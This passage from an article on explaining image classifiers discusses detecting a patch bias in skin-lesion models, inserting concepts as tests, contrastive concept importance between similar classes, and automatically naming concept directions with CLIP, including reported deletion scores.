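| Penalty on both outputs | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

With the first penalty, the network recognises only 17% of malignant lesions that have a patch, because it still treats a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The penalty seems to work if the test pictures have no patches. The second penalty does not remove the bias either, as the last column shows. The network recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but 43% with one. Its accuracy on patch-free pictures matches that of a network trained without the bias, and Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is gone.

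Removing concepts only from malignant pictures would not reveal this bias, because the malignant pictures in the training set had no patches. Adding a patch to a malignant picture would reveal it, as would removing the patch from a benign picture and seeing the "malignant" score rise. For the tram classifier, the second test would be to remove the tyres from pictures of buses and record the "tram" score, which OCCAM's contribution score leaves out.

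Softmax makes such a rise hard to interpret, because the "tram" score would also go up if the tyres had merely supported "bus". A user who sees all the scores can compare "tram" with a class that has nothing to do with tyres, such as "macaw". The ratio of two softmax scores depends only on the difference between the two classes' raw outputs. So if adding tyres lowers "tram" relative to "macaw", the tyres count against "tram" itself, provided that they do not affect the raw output for "macaw".

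Countless concepts are absent from any photograph, so the user needs a way to choose which ones to insert. An ontology of removals could suggest candidates. For example, a concept that strongly supports "bus" is a reasonable one to add to a picture of a tram. An inserted object also covers part of the scene and may look out of place, so as a control the user should also insert an irrelevant object of the same size.

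### Why one class and not another

Encoded absences matter most between similar classes, and Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure concepts for exactly such pairs. Instead of the output for one class, they explain the margin between two:

margin = raw output for class a − raw output for class b

Suppose a concept adds 3.0 to the score for "beagle" and 2.8 to the score for "English foxhound". It is important for recognising a beagle, but contributes only 0.2 to choosing "beagle" over "English foxhound". Another concept that adds 0.5 to "beagle" and 1.5 to "English foxhound" contributes −1.0 to that choice, so it favours the foxhound even though it supports "beagle".

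The method extracts ten concepts per class from the activations of a ResNet50 and uses gradients to calculate each one's share of the margin. In the real beagle example, one generally important concept mattered little for the choice, while a concept that had seemed less important clearly favoured the foxhound. Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for 202 pairs of classes, which moved the margin more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary ranking by importance was clearest for concepts that favour the other class. The concepts have no names, so a person has to look at example crops and decide what each shows.

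An OCCAM user could calculate the margin before and after every removal without access to the network's internals, because with softmax scores it equals ln(pₐ/p_b), up to rounding. The activations add a set of concepts that comes from the network rather than from a language model's description of the picture.

### Lighting, texture and layout

Lighting and "night time" have no outline to mask. A texture such as fur occupies the same pixels as the animal, so painting it out removes the animal too. Layout is a relation between things, so removing a car from the left lane tests the car and its position together.

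A user with black-box access can still test such factors with other edits. She can darken the photograph, smooth the fur inside the animal's mask or move the car to the other lane, and compare the scores as before. Each edit needs its own tool and its own control. Darkening a street also hides detail, for instance, so a lower score may come from the lost detail rather than the change in light.

With internal access a concept needs no mask, as with the stripes and colours that TCAV represents as directions in the activations. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, attach names to such directions automatically. A language model first lists 25 short phrases for a class, which may describe parts, textures, materials or context, such as "crowd in the background". CLIP then estimates how well each phrase fits each location in the training pictures. These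 estimates form a fixed matrix S, and the method looks for the matrix W that best reproduces the network's activations A:

A ≈ S · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction for one of the phrases. Earlier methods of this type learn both matrices, and a person must then name the directions.

Akash and colleagues tested the directions on 500 ImageNet classes by deleting the most important directions from the activations and measuring how much the predictions worsened. The deletion score was 0.902, where higher is better. It fell to 0.507 when the method learned S freely, so tying the directions to language made them matter more to the classifier. FACE, a competing method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.939. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and local, the named concepts scored higher, at 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE.

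None of these scores measures whether the names are right. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fitting would leave the directions and the deletion scores unchanged. To check a name, a user could edit the ears in the photograph and see whether the activation along the "pointy ears" direction falls.
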